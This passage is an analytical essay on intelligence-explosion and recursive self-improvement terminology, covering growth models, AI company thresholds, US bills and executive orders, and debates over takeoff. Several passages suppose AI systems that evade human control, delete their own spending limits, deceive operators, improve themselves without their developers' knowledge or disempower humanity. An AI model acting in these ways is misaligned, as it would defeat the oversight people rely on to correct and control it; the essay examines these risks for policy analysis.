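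Anthropic's policy still depends partly on locality, or whether one project is far ahead of the others. If Anthropic has a model over the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Yudkowsky feared that if one project got far ahead, nobody could stop its AI, while Anthropic's policy assumes that a lead gives the company time to stop. The two ideas are compatible, but the policy offers less protection in a close race, where several companies might cross the threshold within weeks of one another and none would have to wait.

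### When does automated research speed itself up?

A company can cross these thresholds without starting a runaway process. If AI made research five times as fast but each further discovery were much harder to find, research would speed up and then slow down. In a 2025 paper, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out a way to distinguish a temporary speedup from a "software intelligence explosion", in which all the progress comes from better algorithms and the number of chips stays the same.

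Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research the same chips can do, and let E be all the research effort that has gone into it so far. The model assumes that

S = E^r

so each doubling of the total effort doubles the quality r times over. Once AI does all the research, new effort arrives at a rate proportional to S:

dE/dt = E^r

This is the growth equation from the FOOM debate with r in place of k. The next step is to ask how long each doubling of quality takes. It needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the doubling before, and the AI now works twice as fast. So each doubling takes

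2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the last one. At r = 1 the extra difficulty and the extra speed cancel exactly. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.2 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 19 days |

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. Yudkowsky asked for this sort of number in 2013, when nobody had one. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

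At the top of the range, where r = 1.9, it takes seven doublings before the next one takes a tenth as long as the first, and by then the software is about 130 times as good as at the start. At the bottom, where r = 1.2, it takes twenty doublings, and the software has to become about a million times as good. Nobody knows whether a millionfold improvement is possible on the same chips, or whether r would stay above 1 along the way. The historical estimates of r come from easy discoveries, which may run out.

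Of the three companies, only Anthropic tries to test for anything like r. It requires the trend to point to further acceleration, which roughly means that each doubling must take less time than the last. OpenAI's condition could also be met at r = 0.8, because progress could take a fifth of the time it used to for several months before the pace began to fall.

### What might hold it back

AI researchers need computers for their experiments as well as for their thinking. Suppose that, with the same chips for experiments, a hundred times as much thinking yields only ten times as much progress, because useful effort grows with the square root of S. The equation becomes

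dE/dt = S^½ = E^(r/2)

and the doublings get shorter only if r is above 2. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would then fall short. A modest change in an assumption about experiments therefore reverses the conclusion.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. The limited data suggest that a software explosion can't happen if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a huge model. But researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones, and better research might improve those predictions. Companies added researchers and chips at the same time, so it's hard to tell from past data which produced the progress.

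Work that AI can't do could also slow everything else. If AI did 90% of a fixed series of research tasks instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the whole series would go only ten times as fast. AI would have to remove at least half of the time research takes to reach Anthropic's doubling, and at least four-fifths to reach OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. A July 2026 paper by Davidson and colleagues, which Chan and colleagues cite, finds that an explosion could still occur if the automated share rises fast enough. But the paper considers automation of hardware research as well as software. No one has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

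Training also takes time. The largest runs can last three months or more, and a model can't help design its successor until it exists. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord concludes that growth can't become infinite unless the time between generations rapidly approaches zero. Without that, there would be no mathematical singularity, but there could still be an explosion in a looser sense. If a new generation came every three months and each was ten times as capable by some measure as the last, AI would become 10,000 times as capable in a year. Developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, though nobody knows how far that can go.

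The last constraint is data. The supply of text on the Internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. AI can replace some of that text by attempting problems and learning from whether it succeeded, which works well in mathematics and programming. This might also work for AI research, since a program can test a change and see whether training improves. In biology, testing an idea may take months of laboratory work. A software explosion could therefore produce an AI that is extremely good at AI research but still has to wait for experiments in biology.

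### What the companies have measured

By 2026 the companies had their own measurements of how much work AI was doing. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also estimated that the share of its AI research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in March to 26% in August.

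The second figure is more informative, because a person can spend a week deciding what to build and let AI write all the code in an hour. But it doesn't measure speed. If AI did 26% of a fixed series of tasks instantly and left the others unchanged, the whole series would go 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with much of the other 74%, or smaller, if AI mainly takes over tasks that weren't delaying the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is another reason for caution.

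OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built what it calls an automated research intern. The intern does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that the company claims its AI agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. If so, OpenAI has four times as much research labour as its people alone provide. If progress rose with the square root of labour, that would double its speed, and the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical threshold would need twenty-five times the labour.

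The square root is only an illustration, but some discount is necessary because agents may spend many of their days on experiments that no researcher would have thought worth a day, and they make mistakes that people have to find. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's own debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. But they also report that AI systems have done better than human experts at solving one safety research problem and, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will work.

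Neither company has declared its upper threshold for self-improvement crossed. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the threshold in force at the time, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic has not since reported a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

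Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the loop as a whole. Citing *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, a July 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, they write that the productivity gains so far "have not yet reached the threshold needed to trigger an intelligence explosion", though newer systems are probably getting close. In the r model, for example, the loop speeds up only if each doubling of software quality raises the amount of useful research by at least 44% at r = 1.9, or 78% at r = 1.2. Companies could try to measure this, but they would have to know how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. Most such figures exist only inside the companies, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report them.

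### "Starting" and "not yet"

Also in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

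Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Their "not yet" and Amodei's "starting" can both be true because they refer to different things. Amodei was describing the mechanism, in which AI now helps to build the next AI. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by its result, an acceleration that fits years of progress into "months or less". The mechanism can operate at a low level for a long time before it produces that result, and it may never produce it.

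OpenAI's use of the term is harder to reconcile with Amodei's. Its safety framework equates recursive self-improvement (RSI) with fully automated research. By that definition, RSI isn't starting anywhere, because AI doing a quarter of the work, or even 90%, is not full automation. However, InfoCom reports that OpenAI's September proposal for international standards described RSI as a process in which AI takes on a larger part of developing the next generation. That definition allows for degrees, so it fits Amodei's sentence well. OpenAI added "fully autonomous" to keep the stricter meaning available. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes it as saying that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today".

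Much now depends on the adjective attached to "recursive self-improvement". OpenAI opposes the "fully autonomous" kind until it can be done safely, and Anthropic's threshold is the onset of the "dramatic" kind. Without an adjective, the term covers everything from a programmer's assistant to a laboratory with no people in it, so two companies can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it has begun.

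The meaning of "intelligence explosion" also varies. Anthropic's twofold test, which would fit two years of progress into one, falls short of Chan and colleagues' definition, while OpenAI's fivefold test, which would fit two years into about five months, would probably meet it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the term more broadly, for the compression of decades of scientific, technological and intellectual development into years or months. AI could become far better at improving AI well before it had that effect on the rest of science. Press coverage mixes the terms. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which is close to what Amodei said was starting but far from Vinge's point where our models of the world stop working.

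### A limit on ability instead of speed

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of rule. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still reliably monitor what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman argued that even an AI with the right aims might be hard to control if it were far beyond human understanding.

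This limit would apply to an AI's capability, however quickly the AI reached it and whoever or whatever designed the AI. Yudkowsky's December 2008 definition of FOOM also concerned ability, since it required an AI to be much smarter than anything else around. Speed would still matter, because if a new generation arrived every four weeks and a thorough safety test took eight, a company could be two generations past a limit before it had the results.

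OpenAI suggested comparing models by their perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that typically gives the correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly as models improve. But Pachocki, who had called for shared measures of progress a week earlier, conceded that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A model could therefore become much better at research while its perplexity hardly changed. OpenAI has published the values for its own models, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders can't check them.

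## Which of these terms reached legislators and governments?

Two of the terms have reached bills in the US Congress. Senators defined "artificial superintelligence" in a bill in September 2025, and a year later members of both houses wanted to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. That same month, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Bostrom had used "superintelligence" for something beyond humanity's combined intellect, but in official American usage the word now covers all AI, including spam filters.

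FOOM, "takeoff", "timelines" and "intelligence explosion" did not turn up in the 2025 bill, Trump's order or the sponsors' summary of the main 2026 bill. The documents compared here date from September 2025 to November 2026 and come from a search for official texts about superintelligence and self-improving AI, so those two terms look more common here than they are in government overall. The comparison leaves out congressional hearings and British and European papers on advanced AI, and it can't show which official used a term first.

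### A definition with no duty attached

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that somebody could easily modify to have them:

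- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions independently, in ways that could plausibly get round human control.

The second characteristic is close to what most people in the field call AGI, because the AI only has to match people. Bostrom's takeoff starts at about that level and ends at strong superintelligence. Under the bill's definition, an AI could count as superintelligent on the day it reached human level, which would leave no time for a takeoff between the two. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2028 and Bostrom's superintelligence in 2032 might have to give 2028 for both when answering a senator who used the bill's definition.

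The third characteristic includes part of the mechanism behind FOOM, because the AI must be able to change itself, but the changes don't have to make further changes easier. An AI agent that could delete its own spending limit might meet this condition without becoming more intelligent. "Potentially" and "plausibly" make the condition even easier to meet, since nobody has to have seen the AI change itself.

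Hawley and Blumenthal's definition can be loose because no company's duties depend on it. The duties apply to any developer that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a system. The developer has to join the testing programme and, on request, hand over the code, the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). If it refuses, it may not release the system, and the fine for breaking these rules is at least $1 million a day.

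The bill instead uses "superintelligence" in its instructions to officials, who are to help Congress judge whether AI could reach it, and to prepare options, possibly including nationalisation, "if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise". That condition is a timeline in the forum sense, but it gives no date or probability. One official might act on a 10% chance within five years, while another might wait for a 50% chance within one year. Such vagueness is tolerable in a request for advice, but a court could hardly use the condition to fine a company.

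Officials would also have to report on "automated AI development capabilities", the subject of the companies' self-improvement thresholds. The bill doesn't define that phrase, and it defines a "loss-of-control scenario" so broadly that the definition is nearly useless. Testers who applied it literally would find loss of control in every system they looked at. Any one of seven conditions is enough, and one of them is that an AI behaves contrary to its operators' instructions, which a chatbot does if it writes 300 words when its operator asked for 200.

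*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from the governance team at MIRI, Yudkowsky's old institute, calls the bill "an exciting step" and finds only a handful of small issues. The post argues that the bill would help the government keep up with a rapidly changing field. That would be useful whether the takeoff turned out to be fast or slow, which may be why the bill uses neither word.

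### A definition that could send someone to prison

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban the development of artificial superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

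Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their early summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill Sanders introduced on 23 September covered AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to the sponsors' announcement in Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

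An AI might, for example, be better than people in 40 of 100 domains of intellectual work, equal in 30 and worse in 30. The September 23 wording would not ban it on this ground, because it exceeds people in fewer than half of the domains. The early summary almost certainly would have banned it, because it matches or exceeds people in 70, and it would also meet the second of Hawley and Blumenthal's three conditions.

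The change may have affected systems that already existed. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI began releasing its Astra model, and Axios reported that the company's president thought it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If he was right, a ban on AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks could have outlawed Astra.

Both summaries leave open which people the AI has to outperform. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, while Google DeepMind defines it as AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults. An AI might know more chemistry than nearly everyone alive and still be worse than every working chemist, so whether it exceeds "human" performance in chemistry depends on which people it is compared with.

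An AI can also count as superintelligent if it is able to destroy or disempower humanity, even if it isn't good at most things. An AI that was mediocre at law, mathematics and conversation but could plan and carry out a deadly pandemic might qualify. Under this second test, "superintelligent" describes how dangerous a system is instead of how generally intelligent it is. There may be good reasons to ban such a system whatever people call it.

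Nobody can run an experiment to settle whether an AI could disempower humanity. Testers can measure narrower abilities, such as breaking into computers or deceiving an operator, and experts can then argue about whether those abilities would be enough. Hanson and Yudkowsky never settled a question of this kind, and a prosecutor would have to prove that a particular AI could disempower humanity.

The bill uses a numerical threshold for its temporary measures, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill would stop developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning systems that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its safety rules.

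In November 2026, the House and Senate versions of the bill, H.R. 10538 and S. 5493, were both in committee. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

### When has a model improved itself?

Casar told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* interprets as self-improvement without human input. In the sponsors' announcement, he described it more plainly as "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The Standard adds that the bill would restrict systems that could help to create superintelligence. "Help" is much broader than "instead of humans", because it could cover an AI that only assists human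 programmers.

Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, went further with his planned Human Control Over AI Act, according to a CNBC report relayed in Stan (2026), *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. The Act would ban models that "recursively self-improve" and models that alter their own main goals or the controls people use to contain them and switch them off. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. Companies would need a licence to train models, independent auditors would work inside every leading laboratory, and employees who disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties.

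Khanna said he had based the bill on talks with AI safety groups, including Yudkowsky's old institute, MIRI, and not on what AI executives had asked for. These talks are the most direct link found so far between the FOOM debate and a legislative proposal, since Khanna wanted to ban the mechanism at the centre of Yudkowsky's argument.

It is hard to decide what would break the ban. If "recursively self-improve" covers any AI that does part of the work on its successor, the bill would stop the whole industry at once, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both doing this when Khanna announced his plan. If it covers only research with no people involved, which OpenAI denied anyone was doing, the bill would stop nobody.

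An interpretation between these two would have to specify who did the work, which can be hard to determine. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 changes to the code that trains its successor and writes all of them. An engineer spends ten seconds on each, rejects 20 and approves the rest, which takes less than three hours in total. The company could describe this as a person making every decision, while a regulator could describe it as the AI designing the next AI.

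Casar's pause forbids anybody to modify a covered model, so an inspector would only have to establish that the model had changed, which is much easier than establishing who was responsible. But the pause also stops people from modifying models to make them safer.

### A speed limit

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlined legislation that he said included "a speed limit on recursive self-improvement". According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the outline includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. He also wanted risk assessments before training, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators inside the companies.

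A waiting period limits how many times a year the loop can go round. If W is the wait and D is the time it takes to develop the next model, both in days, the number of generations in a year is at most

365 / (W + D)

| Time to develop a model | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 1 day | 365 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The rule makes only a modest difference while development is slow. It would matter far more if AI made development very fast, because even instant development could produce no more than about six generations a year with the shorter wait, or four with the longer one. Toby Ord's condition for infinite growth was that the time between generations must approach zero, which the rule would prevent. A takeoff that needed several generations could not finish within days, so it would be moderate or slow by Bostrom's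 definitions.

The limit applies to the number of steps, not their size. If every generation were ten times as capable as the last by some measure, two generations a year would still mean a hundredfold gain each year. A company could keep using its older models for research while the new one was on hold. It might also call a large improvement an update, unless the law carefully defined what counts as a new model. The rule binds companies, so it would not stop an AI that was already improving itself without its developer's knowledge, which is closer to what Yudkowsky feared.

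Casar answered Amodei that AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal, however slowly it arrives. They disagree partly about whether extra time would make such systems controllable. Amodei thinks safety research can catch up if development slows, while the case for Casar's permanent ban doesn't depend on the speed of takeoff.

### "Super Intelligence" by presidential order

Trump took up the word for another reason. On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made intelligence "sound fake" and that American documents would use "super" instead. A week later he signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy papers. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which reprints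 the order, suggests he wanted to improve the technology's image when 71% of Americans in one poll preferred stricter limits on it.

The order's opening section describes systems that do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence, but the order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever existing federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises that law as covering any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, so a program that suggests films would qualify.

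The White House soon used the term "super intelligence" for ordinary software. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that it described America.gov, a new website where people can ask questions about government services, this way. The site runs on models from Google and xAI, and the administration expected to add passport renewals later in the year.

Under this definition, there can't be a takeoff from AGI to superintelligence, because every AGI and most earlier software would count as Super Intelligence. The order has no separate name for what Bostrom meant. If the Sanders–Casar bill became law while the order was in force, the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to call its subject "Super Intelligence" in its reports while enforcing a permanent ban on "artificial superintelligence".

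The order has had little legal effect so far. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note to companies, explains that it changes no statute, puts no duty on private parties and carries no penalty. But Trump wrote in October that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". On 28 November he wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory, according to Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026). In the post as quoted by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, Trump doesn't explain whom such a rule would cover.

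The order's deadline for proposing a better definition also expired that day. Trump had given his science adviser 60 days to propose wording for Congress and recommend whether the new term should replace "artificial intelligence" in existing laws. No published proposal has turned up, though the order doesn't specify whether the adviser has to publish one. A new definition could matter much more than the new name, because companies' obligations under an AI law depend on what it counts as AI, and Congress could widen or narrow that definition.

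### The accord

Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on the day of the order. Despite its title, it is about the models that these companies were already building. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of checks:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, with attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
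2. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that somebody fixes the problems.

These dangers depend on what a model can do, regardless of how long it took to gain those abilities. A company could carry out all four checks without any view about takeoff. It is unclear how useful the checks would be, because the companies chose different tests in the past and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text allows that governments may one day turn it into law.

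At the signing, Trump came closer than the documents do to one of the claims that make up FOOM. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said, adding that there would probably be no second place. That is a claim about locality, with a country rather than a single project as the runaway leader. He didn't explain why the loser could not catch up. Yudkowsky's explanation was a feedback loop, which rivalry with China doesn't supply.

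### One dialogue, two names

The new name, "super intelligence", reached diplomacy within days. On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) still used "AI" for talks between the two governments. After Trump met Xi Jinping later that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". But The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) attributed the new name to the American side and described China as still using "AI".

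In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the talks as "a new dialogue with China on SI". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes the phrase but uses "AI" in its headline. Bessent expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgement in command. They were also setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

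For now the two names need not cause a disagreement, since the order's "SI" and ordinary "AI" cover the same technology. Their meanings could differ if the United States adopted a narrower definition of SI, such as one covering only the most advanced models. Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using SI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. If SI means all AI, the promise covers a cheap drone's targeting software. If it means only advanced models, the United States may treat that software as exempt while China treats it as covered. The promise would not apply to any existing system if SI meant superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

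The VOA article shows how easily the two senses are confused. It defines SI as what people commonly call artificial intelligence, and it calls AI researchers SI scientists. It then quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on the difficulty of controlling a "superintelligence that is 1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". A reader who had just learned that SI means AI could reasonably think Wang was describing a chatbot.

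The warning channel will need more exact terms than the dialogue's title, because each government has to know which incidents oblige it to call. "Serious" lets the caller decide, and the caller may be embarrassed by the incident and prefer to wait. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition of loss of control would cover so many incidents that the two governments would be calling each other constantly. A criterion such as "an AI has broken into a computer system in the other country" would be narrow enough to check, though it would miss incidents confined to one country.

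### Why a duty needs a different word from a forecast

A forecast can be useful when nobody knows whether it is right. A duty has to tell a company what it must do today, and an official has to be able to show that the company didn't do it. The texts from these fifteen months differ most in what that official would have to look at:

| Date | Text | The older term in it | What an official would check |
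|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Superintelligence, defined | Whether training took more than 10²⁶ operations |
| 23 September 2026 | Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, defined | At least 10²⁵ operations for the pause, and the definition itself for the ban |
| 28 September 2026 | Khanna's plan, as CNBC reported it | Recursive self-improvement | Whether a model improves itself |
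| 29 September 2026 | Trump's order | Super Intelligence, defined as AI | Whether an agency used the new name |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei's outline | Recursive self-improvement | How many days a company waited |

A legal duty could depend on "timelines" only through someone's probability estimate. Suppose a law required a company to stop when superintelligence was more likely than not within two years. If the company's experts put the probability at 40% and the regulator's experts put it at 60%, the company would continue, the regulator would object, and no fact available that day would show who was right. OpenAI's Charter contains a similar promise, and critics have raised the same problem with it. "Takeoff" would also be hard to use in a rule, because under Christiano's test nobody can classify a takeoff until world output has doubled, and by then the rule would be too late.

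The number of training operations has neither problem. Engineers often estimate it as six times the number of parameters in the model times the number of pieces of text it trains on. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion pieces of text needs

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

The company can do this calculation before it starts the run, and an inspector can compare the result with the size of the computer and the length of the run. This model would fall under Sanders and Casar's pause but just outside Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme.

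The sum doesn't measure how capable the model will be. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a system that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 3 × 10²⁵ next year. In three years it will need less than 4 × 10²⁴, which is below both lines, and it will be just as dangerous. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the new department's secretary would adjust the line every year. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new line, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. If AI research sped up sharply, the line would need to change sooner, but each change would still have to wait for Congress.

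The AI that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about would probably have been below both thresholds from the start. It was a single hand-coded program, and Byrnes's 2025 version likewise needs only a small team and not much computing power. A threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations rests on the assumption that dangerous AI will come from very large training runs. That was a sensible assumption about the companies of 2026, but it means that the duties easiest to enforce would not apply to FOOM in its original form. The Sanders–Casar ban covers every person and entity, so it would apply to a superintelligence built in a basement, but inspectors would have to know the project existed.

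## Do the looser meanings change public arguments about AI?

On 9 August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, David Sacks, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He meant the forecast of a "rapid take-off" to AGI, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others "in the dust" and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". The economist Tyler Cowen endorsed the post and reprinted it in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

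### Which forecast had failed?

Sacks's evidence was that the leading models had similar benchmark scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different strengths. He thought the overtaking "shouldn't be possible" in a rapid takeoff. He counted five major American companies competing vigorously and called the situation "Goldilocks", though he said it could change.

All of this is evidence about locality. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took the main point to be that one model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched. Sacks also had his own reason to care about locality, because he thought the most likely dystopia was a marriage of corporate and state power, which is harder to arrange when several strong companies compete.

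His description fits the FOOM of 2008, since Yudkowsky expected one self-improving AI to outgrow everything else. But Yudkowsky had said only that this was likely at some point, so his prediction could not have failed by 2025. *AI 2027* did give dates, and it placed the decisive events two years after Sacks's post. Christiano, who also worried about AI risk, expected many well-funded groups to advance together, which is what Sacks saw. Sacks's evidence therefore supports Christiano's side of an old argument among the people Sacks called doomers.

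Sacks also placed the takeoff earlier. Bostrom's takeoff begins at roughly human-level AI, while Sacks wrote of a takeoff "to AGI", which would end at that level or pass through it. Fortune (2025) repeated the phrase and explained it as a runaway scenario with a single AI. Under Bostrom's definition, competition between models that are not yet human-level comes before the takeoff, so it can't show how the takeoff will go.

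The growth equation from the FOOM debate shows why close competition is weak evidence. Take the curve with k = 1.5, and suppose a second company follows exactly the same curve but is always 0.05 units of time behind:

| Time | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 1.9 | 400 | 178 | 2.25 |
| 1.98 | 10,000 | 816 | 12 |

At time 1 the two companies are so close that a good month could put the follower ahead. The lag never changes, but the leader still ends up far ahead. The first row alone doesn't show whether this will happen or the companies will stay level.

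Sacks still had a point. Yudkowsky had thought the decisive idea might come from a neglected corner of the field, but by 2025 many rich companies were using similar methods. That should lower anyone's estimate of the chance that one project pulls far ahead of the rest, but it is not nearly enough to call the idea "wrong".

### What his critics answered

Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* replied with an argument about the speed of progress. It said that nobody should have expected a leap from GPT-5, which was not much bigger than earlier models, and that GPT-5 fell on METR's exponential trend for task length. It also raised the concern that people like Sacks would gain a false sense of security. This is a good answer to anyone who thought AI had stalled, but Sacks had praised the "strong improvement" in the models. A model on trend doesn't refute him, because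 the takeoff he described would have required one company to progress faster than the trend.

The White House official Sriram Krishnan went further than Sacks. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, reports that Krishnan called AGI any time soon "disproven". Mowshowitz complained that people who made this claim often turned out, when pressed, to mean a very narrow window, but still wanted policy to assume that AGI was decades away. He compared them to someone who heard a warning about Covid in November 2019 and called it a false alarm in February 2020 because nobody they knew had caught it.

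The complaint about "imminent" is right. If AGI doesn't arrive by 2025, that counts heavily against a forecast of 2025, a little against one of 2028 and hardly at all against one of 2040. The comparison with Covid is less fair, because by February 2020 doctors had identified the virus and watched it spread. A forecaster who is mistaken about AGI can also claim every year that it is at the same early stage.

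Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) uses the same evidence to update numerical forecasts for a stated endpoint, AI that can fully automate AI research and development. It lowers the chance of reaching that endpoint by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, but lowers the chance by the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%. The year's results therefore counted against the shortest timelines, as Sacks's supporters might have said, but barely affected the forecast for four years later. One reason for the lower 2029 estimate was that the length of tasks AI could do would need to double every 96 days to reach month-long tasks, at 80% reliability, by the start of 2028. The paper gives that about a one-in-four chance.

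### What Sacks said next

On the podcast *All-In*, which he co-hosts, Sacks said that people could now see "we're not in like a loop of recursive self-improvement". All-In Predictions (2025), an anonymous site that grades the hosts' forecasts, recorded this as a prediction that no such loop would produce a single runaway superintelligence through at least 2028, and marked it inconclusive. The quoted remark is about the present and gives no year. The recorded prediction would also be wrong only if a loop both began and produced such a superintelligence. If three companies automated their research at the same time and none pulled ahead, the prediction would still be correct even though the loop had begun.

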